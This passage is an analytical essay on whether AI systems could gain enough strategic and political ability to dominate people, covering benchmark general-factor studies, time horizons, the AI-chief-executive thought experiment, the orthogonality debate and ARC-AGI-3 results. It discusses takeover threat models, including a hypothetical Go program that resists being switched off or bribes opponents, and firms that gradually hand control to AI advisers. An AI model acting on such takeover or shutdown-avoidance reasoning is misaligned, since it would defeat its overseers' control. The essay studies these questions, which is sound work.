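2. Direct training is impractical for a job such as running a company. Success depends on the firm, its competitors and governments, and on how they all change over decades. Nobody can simulate that well, and reinforcement learning often takes billions of attempts, far more than the world's chief executives could supply.
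3. Humans do such jobs anyway. They use skills such as abstraction, fast learning and language, which evolution and childhood gave them through quite different tasks.
4. Language models have begun to generalise too. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word, and it then set records on other language tasks without any training on them.
5. Developers can therefore train AI systems on tasks with plenty of data and expect the skills to carry over to business, science and government.

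Yudkowsky and Soares are similarly confident because humans, despite the limitations of their intelligence, reached the Moon, even though their ancestors never practised anything like that.

The argument is weakest where it moves from humans to AI, because that step works only if the tasks developers have in plenty teach skills that transfer as well as those learned in ancestral life. Our ancestors lived among allies, rivals and liars, so they learned politics directly and only much later applied their abilities to distant problems such as the Moon landing. The continuity view requires transfer in the opposite direction, from code and mathematics to politics, and human history offers no clear precedent for that. The comparison of children with apes raises the same doubt, since the children's great advantage was in social tasks.

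Ngo considers a version of this objection, in which some researchers think that general intelligence arose only because our ancestors were in a social arms race. He replies that developers could recreate such conditions in artificial environments. If so, present methods might still be enough, but only if AI systems got a new kind of practice, against opponents.

Human generalisation also has gaps. Sotala reports a comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, test pilots, accountants and chess masters perform well, while court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. The difference is largely due to feedback. A weather forecaster, for example, faces the same task every day and soon learns whether she was right. Anyone seeking power has to choose staff and judge a rival's intentions, which is close to what personnel selectors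 and intelligence analysts do badly despite years of experience. This is a reason to doubt that AI would acquire such skills by generalising, but it also means that AI might not need to be very good at them to be better than people.

Ngo thought that direct training alone might automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. The recent gains in mathematics may therefore have little to do with the kind of generalisation that his argument depends on. It matters whether AI abilities rise together because they share a common source or because developers are working on all of them.

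### How strongly do AI abilities go together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single dimension of ability, a *general factor*, accounted for much of the difference in people's scores across tests. Researchers now look for a general factor in AI systems.

They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to the same average and spread, then calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates. Finally, they look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the *first principal component*, and the researchers report what share of all the variation in the table it accounts for. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the share is

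$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

With five tests, the share would be 20% if the tests were unrelated, 60% if every correlation were 0.5, and 100% if models ranked in the same order, with the same gaps, on every test. *Factor analysis* is a similar method, but it first sets aside the variation unique to each test, so its percentages aren't directly comparable. To rule out chance, researchers run the same calculation on same-sized tables of random numbers.

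AI models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Other studies have examined different sets of benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed five well-known tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard, including four that imitate paid professional work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten benchmarks from the same leaderboard. An earlier study by the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac covered more models than any of these.

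| Analysis | AI systems | Tests | Share of the first dimension | Share after removing the trend with release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | – |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% (of shared variation) | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |

For comparison, Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as the typical figure for human intelligence tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a figure of about half, lower than any in the table. It used a broader collection of benchmarks, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores.

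Epoch also publishes the best-known attempt to measure this dimension, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Developers drop old benchmarks once models master them, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no tests in common. The method therefore estimates an ability $C_m$ for each model, along with a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

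$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Intermediate models that took both old and new tests link the two ends of the scale. Epoch reports that scores calculated from this single number closely match the real ones. But Ho and colleagues assume one dimension from the start, and the close match could have more than one cause.

### The release-date problem

The most obvious alternative explanation is that newer models are better at everything. Suppose that a model's skill at coding is $T + E_1$ and its skill at negotiation is $T + E_2$. Here $T$ is the progress developers had made by its release date, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are unrelated quirks of the model. Let $T$ have a variance of 9 across all models and each quirk a variance of 1. The two skills then have a covariance of 9 and a variance of 10 each, so their correlation is

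$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{10 \times 10}} = 0.9$$

Models released on the same day have the same $T$, so only the quirks vary and the correlation between skills is zero. Across different release dates, five such skills would produce a first component of 92%, larger than any in the table. Yet a model better at coding than others of the same date would be no more likely to be better at negotiation.

Epoch AI warns of this problem in its own correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. To see how much it matters, suppose that release date accounts for a share $d$ of the variation in each test, and that models of the same date have a correlation of $r_0$. The correlation across all models is then

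$$r = d + (1-d)\,r_0$$

In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each test. If it accounted for about 60% in every test and nothing else linked them, the tests would still correlate at 0.6, and the first component would account for 68% of the total variation, which is most of the 90% he found. But after he subtracted the trend over time from each test, the remaining differences still had an average correlation of 0.71. Models that were unusually good at one test for their release date tended to be good at the others too. With only 19 models, the exact correlation could easily be wrong.

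Zhu's larger and more recent sample gives a similar result. Release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor, and adjusting for it lowers the factor's share by about 15 percentage points. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point increase to a 33-point decrease. Zhu reports that Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

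The general factor therefore remains after both adjustments, but it is unclear how much of it the adjustments should have removed. Zhu points out that newer models have better algorithms and data, so the trend with date includes real progress. If a single underlying ability had been growing steadily, subtracting the trend would also subtract much of that ability.

What remains after the adjustment is also ambiguous. Among models available on the same day, some are better at everything because they are larger, and others because their developers could pay for more training material in every subject. If size were the reason, that would support the continuity view, since making a model larger would be raising many abilities at once. More training material would show only that rich companies can afford to work on many subjects.

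### One ability or many?

Epoch calls these two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, models have many abilities that each take separate work, and developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

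After removing the first component, Epoch found a second that was only just distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics for their general level. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this did not make its models of the time exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch takes this as weak evidence for a contingent world. Coding and mathematics both have answers that can be checked, so skill at coding presumably carries over even less to politics than to mathematics.

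After Krakauer removed the first component, the remaining variation also formed groups. Competition mathematics scores still correlated positively with scores on graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic scores with scores on short programming problems. Most other pairs correlated negatively, which he interprets as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But subtracting the component produces negative correlations by itself. The component is close to a plain average of the five tests, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. The average correlation expected from this alone is $-1/(5-1)$, or −0.25, and he found −0.24. The groups may well be real, but the negative correlations are weak evidence for them.

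In a more practical test, Zhu predicted scores on each benchmark of professional work from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and a version with three factors for 81%. A single number therefore predicts most of the variation, even for work that resembles a job. But the eleven predictors included the other three benchmarks of professional work. Zhu did not try to predict all four from academic tests alone, which would have been a harder test of generality.

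A contingent world would weaken Ngo's argument but would not by itself refute the continuity view. Developers could still train every ability separately, and Epoch sees no limit in principle to how many they could cover. Progress would then depend on continued investment and on practice material for each skill. Customers will pay for AI that negotiates contracts or plans a marketing campaign, but nobody has a supply of graded practice in outmanoeuvring a government.

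### The missing tests of politics and strategy

A general factor can only describe the tests that went into it. If none of those tests involves an opponent, even a factor that explained all the variation in scores would not show how well a model performs against one.

None of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's study or the five in Krakauer's requires a model to defeat a rival. The closest to a social test is τ-Bench, a family of benchmarks in which a model deals with a simulated customer. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, the two τ-Bench tests had a weaker link to the main factor than the other two benchmarks of professional work did, and one of them stood apart from the rest of the professional group. The estimates are too imprecise to conclude that social skill is separate, but they don't suggest that it is especially close to the general factor.

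Epoch's collection comes closer to testing strategy because it includes Balrog, a set of video games. Balrog's weight in the first component is 0.27, almost the same as that of a mathematics competition (0.28), which is some evidence that planning in an unfamiliar setting improves along with mathematics. But these games test a player against an environment rather than an opponent trying to win. Epoch AI also leaves out of its index any benchmark scored with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another, because scores in the index must be between 0 and 1. Tournaments between models usually produce Elo ratings, so the index tends to exclude tests against opponents, which matter most here.

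Adding tests named after the right abilities might not be enough. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. Safety may improve with capability, or those tests may mostly measure how well a model understands the question. A written quiz about office politics would have the same weakness, because a model might answer every question correctly and still lose a promotion to an experienced colleague.

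Creative work is another area without an answer key. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in their scores. This suggests that models good at one kind of creative work tend to be good at the others, but it doesn't show that creative abilities improve whenever coding does.

### Time horizons in other fields

Correlations show whether models that are good at one thing are also good at another, but not how good they are at each. A time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, allows a rough comparison. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure beyond software and found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different absolute levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

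In an early version of the comparison, models had roughly similar horizons in software, science questions and mathematics contests, but horizons about a hundredth as long when they had to operate ordinary computer programs. Those computer tasks were simple. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, people typically needed under two minutes and succeeded 73% of the time, while the best systems of 2025 succeeded a little over 40% of the time. The same systems could quickly find a fact in documents that would take most people days to read.

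Large gaps of this kind are compatible with the continuity view if AI is improving at the same pace in the weaker field. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, so at four months per doubling the weaker field is a little over two years behind. On this view, political skill might be a field where AI is a few years behind.

That extrapolation goes well beyond the data. Every field in the early comparison had a clear standard of success. The comparison included self-driving cars, which must anticipate other drivers, but those drivers are not trying to make the car fail. METR's method also requires a human completion time, which researchers can't measure for a task like founding a political movement. We would also expect parallel growth in a contingent world, where developers are improving many separate abilities at once.

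### From checkable tasks to the rest

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, so the continuity view depends heavily on whether this training also improves other work. GPT-2, Ngo's example of generalisation, doesn't settle this, because its abilities came from predicting text. Practice at proofs and programs might teach habits that are useful anywhere, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing a mistake and trying another approach, or it might teach tricks that work only on tasks a program can grade.

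The cleanest experiment would give one of two identical copies of a model further reinforcement learning only on checkable tasks. People who didn't know which copy was which would then judge both on work without an answer key, such as a negotiating plan or a proposal for a new line of research. Comparing models on the market is a poor substitute, because their developers have trained them on many kinds of task at once.

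If this training raised every ability equally, the general factor should have stayed as strong when developers began to rely on the training. Krakauer found that the first component of scores on four tests accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when systems trained to reason at length appeared. The drop would suggest that the new training helped some abilities much more than others, but the later group has only four models, far too few to establish a change. Zhu found a dominant factor in a much larger sample from 2026.

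Epoch notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if training on mathematics and code improved everything else without further training. However, specialised practice could be worth buying even if skills transferred very well, just as professional training is useful after a good general education.

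Models did poorly on those of METR's newer tasks that are hardest to check, which suggests that their skill on ungraded work lags behind their skill at coding. We can't tell from these results whether the gap is closing. To find out, researchers would have to give the same ungraded tasks to successive models and compare the rate of improvement with the rate in coding.

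## Why might domination need a different kind of intelligence?

Current models do better on tasks that a program can grade than on tasks that it can't. Progress on ungraded tasks may lag by only a few years, as supporters of the continuity view predict. Supporters of the difference view suspect that the gap is more permanent. Some argue from how strategy works or from the history of AI, and others from what "intelligence" means. The most testable version of their view is that AI systems lack a particular ingredient, and one such claim was put to an unusually clear test in 2026.

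### Work that people can judge at once

In 2022 Barak and Edelman divided work by how soon anyone can tell whether it is good. A programmer, an architect or a scientist produces something that others can evaluate on its own merits. Engineers can test a bridge's design before anyone builds it, even though the bridge has to stand for decades. The leader of a company or a country chooses a strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. By this division, choosing shares to maximise next week's return is short-term work, while raising a company's value over the next decade is long-term.

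They expect AI to have its main advantage in short-term work. One reason is that events eventually become unpredictable for everybody, so elaborate long-range plans stop paying off. The other concerns training. Suppose a system must take $H$ steps before it receives any reward, and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end. The chance that an attempt earns a reward is then

$$(1-p)^H$$

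If $p$ is 1%, a task of 100 steps succeeds in 37% of attempts, but a task of 1,000 steps succeeds in only about one attempt in 23,000. The training algorithm then has almost nothing to reinforce. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, avoided this problem partly because a game allows few legal moves, and partly because a program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do in a price war.

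Barak and Edelman also wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true, since reinforcement learning now drives much of the progress in coding and mathematics. But those tasks can be checked quickly, and Barak and Edelman had already classed such tasks as short-term. They underestimated the method but were right about where AI would become strong. Learning from rewards that arrive late also remains a problem.

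The best reply uses the same formula. If practice on short tasks reduces $p$ to 0.1%, an AI completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time, and developers can start training on such tasks directly. That training may reduce $p$ again and make still longer tasks feasible. If this process works, we would expect time horizons to grow as they have, from minutes to days.

However, the system has to find out at each stage which steps were mistakes. A programmer usually discovers a dead end within hours or days. A party leader who chooses the wrong ally may not find out for ten years, and she will never know how the other alliance would have turned out. The reply is therefore convincing for long projects whose parts have faults that show up quickly, but much less convincing for political strategy.

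The two kinds of work are also harder to separate than the examples suggest. One commenter on the essay points out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture when it was far from obvious that it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Meanwhile, many executives are thinking about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. If good science requires long-range planning, AI systems that become good scientists will have learned some, though in a field where nobody is trying to make their plans fail.

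### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI throughout. To work out what the second firm gains, they compare two ways of using AI at the top.

An *AI adviser* simulates the effects of possible decisions and makes suggestions to a human, who decides. Each suggestion comes with a reason that the human can check against something measurable. For example, the adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to increase market share.

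An *AI chief executive* chooses the whole long-term strategy. That strategy does not advance through measurable steps, and no short explanation shows why it is good. The firm benefits only if it sticks to the plan, so the owners have to trust the system blindly. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves.

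The all-AI firm has a large advantage only if the best business strategies, like that queen sacrifice, are ones a human can't understand even when someone explains them. If a human can understand them, the other firm can get them from its adviser. Barak and Edelman think the world is too chaotic for inexplicable strategies to work well. They add that checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. For example, quantum mechanics took many scientists a long time to discover, but undergraduates can learn it.

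Barak and Edelman cannot rule out that an AI chief executive would have a superhuman version of the gut feeling that some human executives have, but they saw no evidence for it in the deep learning of 2022. A commenter objects that Barak and Edelman have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to doubt every strategy that humans couldn't match, while AI would need to find only one.

The sharp contrast between adviser and executive also leaves out a gradual route from one to the other. If the adviser's suggestions keep working, a firm that still takes the time to check each one will move more slowly than a rival that has stopped. After some years the human chief executive may be approving everything, although nobody decided to trust the system blindly. Domination includes control that people hand over, so an AI system could come to dominate by giving good advice that people fully understood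 at the time.

If Barak and Edelman are right, there is little room to outperform humans at strategy. That implies no kind of intelligence would give an AI chief executive much advantage over a well-advised human, so it isn't quite the difference view. Trials in which models run real businesses are better evidence on this than a thought experiment.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who spent decades criticising AI research, accused its supporters of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum toward true AI, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon.

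In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) finds the same assumption in how people described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. People called each a step toward something much more general.

The history of AI gives some support to the warning. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a simple early neural network to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and reproduce itself. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. These systems often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that they never thought to write down, and nobody noticed it was missing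 while the systems were succeeding.

But the fallacy shows only that early success is weak evidence, not that there is a gap ahead. Anyone who claims there is a gap needs a separate reason, and Dreyfus's reasons were not always good. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for explaining that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now do.

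Mitchell's own examples also look different in hindsight. Deep Blue's methods led mainly to better chess programs, while GPT-3 was a direct ancestor of the models that now carry out hours of research work. Nobody could have told from how impressive each machine was which of these first steps was on the path to much more general systems.

Steady improvement in what AI already does well doesn't show that it is on the path to domination, because the improvement may stop, or the skills may be of no use in other settings. Improvement may stop when developers run out of tasks with checkable answers. If models went on improving at the same rate beyond that point, that would count against Dreyfus's objection. It would be further evidence against the objection if strategic competence appeared in a weak form and then grew. A system on the way to outmanoeuvring governments should first be able to outmanoeuvre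 careless amateurs, and it should be able to keep an advantage for a week before it can keep one for a year.

Such evidence requires good tests, and Mitchell explains how tests can mislead. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", meaning that programmers would name part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understood. Mitchell thinks researchers do the same when they name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure. Tests of "reading comprehension", for example, covered a narrow version of reading, and machines could often find statistical shortcuts to the right answers. When machines beat human scores on these tests, newspapers announced that computers were becoming better readers than people.

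### Solving a problem and noticing what the problem is

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize the argument for AI risk, which they reconstruct with two premises: superintelligent AI would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns *general intelligence*, the broad human kind, while the premise about goals concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, they can't be combined into a valid argument.

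Much of this question concerns what an AI system would want, but part of it concerns ability. Programs already play Go better than any human, yet they threaten nobody. Müller and Cannon attribute this to the programs working inside a fixed *frame*, the board and the rules. To become dangerous, such a program would have to notice that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. The difference is like that between a soldier who fights well within his orders and a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. If Müller and Cannon are right, getting better at tasks within a fixed frame does not by itself give a system the ability to reason beyond that frame.

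They then argue that a system able to widen its frame this far could also question its goals. They imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts it could have under the standard argument, such as that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. They compare these with thoughts the argument apparently rules out, such as that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to separate the two groups.

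Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental. Every thought on the first list, including noticing the off switch, helps the program win. The program can also consider whether killing everyone would be bad, which is on the second list, but it would conclude that the killing wouldn't be bad because it counts only lost games of Go as bad. Häggström observes that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese, so failing to reach a conclusion is not always a failure of intelligence.

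He allows one exception. The program might give up its goal if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and if knowing them would compel it to obey. He doubts that all three hold.

Häggström has the stronger argument about terminology, because reframing a problem clearly helps a system reach its goals. But calling this ability instrumental doesn't explain how a system acquires it. Training that rewards a model for solving the problem it is given may or may not teach it to notice when that is the wrong problem.

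A language model starts from a better position than a Go program, since its training text covers bribery and off switches as well as Go. It is unclear whether the model uses that knowledge without a prompt. The agents that usually failed to notice that someone had to pick up a child from school presumably knew that schoolchildren need to be picked up.

### What if intelligence has no single scale?

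In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly called a superhuman AI takeover a myth. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless if there is no single scale of intelligence. He also expected the usual engineering trade-off to apply to minds, so that a system built to do everything would always lose to specialised systems at their own tasks.

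In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a more careful version. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Measuring it with one number would require listing the kinds of task, weighting each one and combining the results, but an equally reasonable person could choose other weights and get a very different number. They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", with superhuman insight alongside errors that few humans would make.

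The strong general factor in benchmark scores doesn't imply that humans can be placed on the same scale as language models. That factor ranks the models against one another, and they have similar designs and learned from much the same text.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an AI system's bizarre mistakes do not show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, though they also don't accept a high IQ score as evidence of broad abilities. They discuss *adversarial examples*, pictures altered so slightly that people see no change but an image classifier gives the wrong label. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that the classifiers understood nothing. Humans make strange mistakes too when they fall for optical illusions, and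 nobody treats this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

A system with uneven abilities can therefore still be dangerous. Häggström suggests that an agent becomes more intelligent if it improves on some dimensions and gets worse on none, which requires no overall score. Winning a contest requires even less, because a system only has to be ahead on the dimensions that decide the outcome.

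How much its weaknesses matter depends on how the abilities combine. Suppose that a system has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of four things and a 10% chance at a fifth, and that the chances are independent. If its plan needs all five, the chance of success is

$$0.95^4 \times 0.10 \approx 0.08$$

If each of the five is a separate way to reach the same end, the system is almost certain to succeed with at least one. But a plan that requires hacking, money, allies, secrecy and good timing is no more likely to succeed than its weakest part. The difference view is strongest for such plans, provided the system can't compensate for the weak ability, for instance by paying people who have it.

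A group of specialised AI systems might cover one another's gaps, if something could coordinate them. Kelly's own comparison with physical strength illustrates how. He notes that no single machine beats an average human at every physical task, although machines as a class can outdo any individual at running speed, lifting or precise cutting. Factories have never needed one machine that does everything, because they combine many specialised ones.

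Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. A system could surpass humans in the abilities that matter while still failing at things any adult can do.

### Ingredients said to be missing

Other supporters of the difference view identify specific abilities that current AI lacks. LeCun has argued for years that language models lack a model of the physical world. A small child learns from watching and handling objects that they fall, break and block one another, and LeCun doubts that a system can learn this well enough from text. Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who found it fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec's explanation was that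 perception and movement evolved over a billion years, so people are very good at them without noticing. The same could be true of judging a group's mood or sensing when an ally is about to defect.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has compared language models to ghosts and contrasted them with animals. Evolution builds much of an animal's ability into it before birth, and the animal then learns by acting. A language model acquires its abilities largely by imitating what people have written. Karpathy concludes that the two are different kinds of mind, but he thinks language models could stay unlike animals and still transform the world.

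Patel thinks the main gap is *continual learning*, the way an employee becomes more useful over months on the job. He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student, who has also never played. No notes would be good enough. He thinks people who use language models are in much the same position, because the model does not keep what it learned from yesterday's corrections.

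Barak and Edelman had reasons to think this matters less. They estimated that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens, or word fragments, in a year. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training data is about half a million years' worth (they wrote five million, but their own figures give the lower number). They inferred that training would determine most of a model's fundamental abilities before it was put to work. But most of what an employee learns in her first month is not in those trillion tokens, because it concerns particular clients and colleagues. Similarly, in a struggle for power, the training data would not include what an opponent began doing last week.

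Specific claims about what AI lacks have often not held up. Kelly found no evidence in 2017 that AI performance was improving exponentially, but METR has since found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. Predictions of quick success have often been wrong too. Mitchell recalls that *Business Insider* predicted in 2016 that ten million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020.

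This record is biased, because a claim that AI lacks some ability can be publicly disproved only after someone has built a test of that ability, and researchers build tests of things they know how to score. The test then gives developers a target. Claims that AI lacks political judgement may have survived only because nobody has a good way to test them.

### ARC-AGI-3

Learning in an unfamiliar setting can be tested. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of benchmarks designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI. The first two were static visual puzzles. The third, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, said in January that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and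 goal acquisition. Working out an unstated goal is close to what Müller and Cannon call finding the frame.

The score in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) depends on how efficiently a player learns. For each level, a baseline number of actions from human players is divided by the number the system takes, and the result is squared. If people need 20 actions and the system needs 40, its efficiency is 50% and it scores 25% for the level. A system that finished every level with three times as many actions as people would score only 11%. A low score can therefore mean that a system fails to finish levels or that it finishes them using more actions than people do.

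A preview of the benchmark in July 2025 seemed to expose a deep gap between people and AI. More than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games and mostly succeeded, while the best AI system reached an action efficiency of 12.58%. The March 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded that even systems good at static reasoning "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence".

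In July 2026, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored so poorly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. OpenAI's own harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. With this harness, the same model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

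GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

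| Model | Harness | Reasoning setting | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | – | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | about $19,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | – |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Many news reports compare this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out that the two results come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement from one model to the next. The harness accounts for the other 37 points. It also mattered more than reasoning, since Astra with reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness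 by 34 points.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This figure almost certainly describes the runs with the Provider Adapter, because a system that beat the human baseline that often would score far above 62.7%. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the result effectively human parity on this benchmark.

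So the survey's claim lasted about six months. Supporters of the continuity view can say that the ability to learn was growing all along, and that the Standard harness hid some of it by discarding the model's memory. Supporters of the difference view can answer that the model lacked memory and engineers had to supply it from outside. Who is right matters little for the question of domination, because an AI system in the real world would come with whatever harness its developers had found to work best. The harness that kept the model's memory improved the test results and lowered the cost of the run.

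How far the result extends matters more. Astra learned the fixed rules of a small game, and it found out quickly whether an action had worked. An employee keeps learning for months, and what she learns changes how she handles later jobs. A system that retains and condenses a conversation might manage this if the conversation could grow long enough, but a game that people finish in one sitting can't test that. The result also does little to answer LeCun's objection, because a few exact rules can completely describe a game on a screen but not a kitchen. None of the games has an opponent who notices what the player has learned and changes the rules in response.

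## Can AI predict world events better than the best people?

Nobody can predict wars or elections as reliably as a player who has learned the fixed rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game can predict what each move will do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit of what any forecaster could do. They think most of the remaining error is *irreducible error*, which nobody could remove because the events themselves are partly random. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

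Any long campaign for power depends on predicting what governments, markets and rivals will do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no kind of intelligence, familiar or new, would predict these things much better than a good human team. A struggle between AI and humanity would then depend more on speed, resources and position.

### How much of the error is irreducible?

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability they announced and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event truly has a chance $\pi$ of happening and a forecaster announces $p$, the score will on average be

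$$\pi(1-\pi) + (p-\pi)^2$$

A better forecaster can shrink the second term to zero, but no forecaster can reduce the first. If the stronger team in a football match has a 60% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster would score 0.24 on average, barely better than the 0.25 of someone who knows nothing about football and guesses 50%.

Daniel Reeves thinks most of the events people care about predicting are like this. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he describes a study he and his colleagues published in 2010. It compared prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, with simple statistical models of American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets were only slightly more accurate.

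Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, for example with salary caps that even out the teams. In the sports data, prediction markets beat someone who always guesses 50% by 0.04 Brier points. Professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat the same guesser by 0.13 points, mostly on geopolitical questions, so world events are evidently much more predictable than football.

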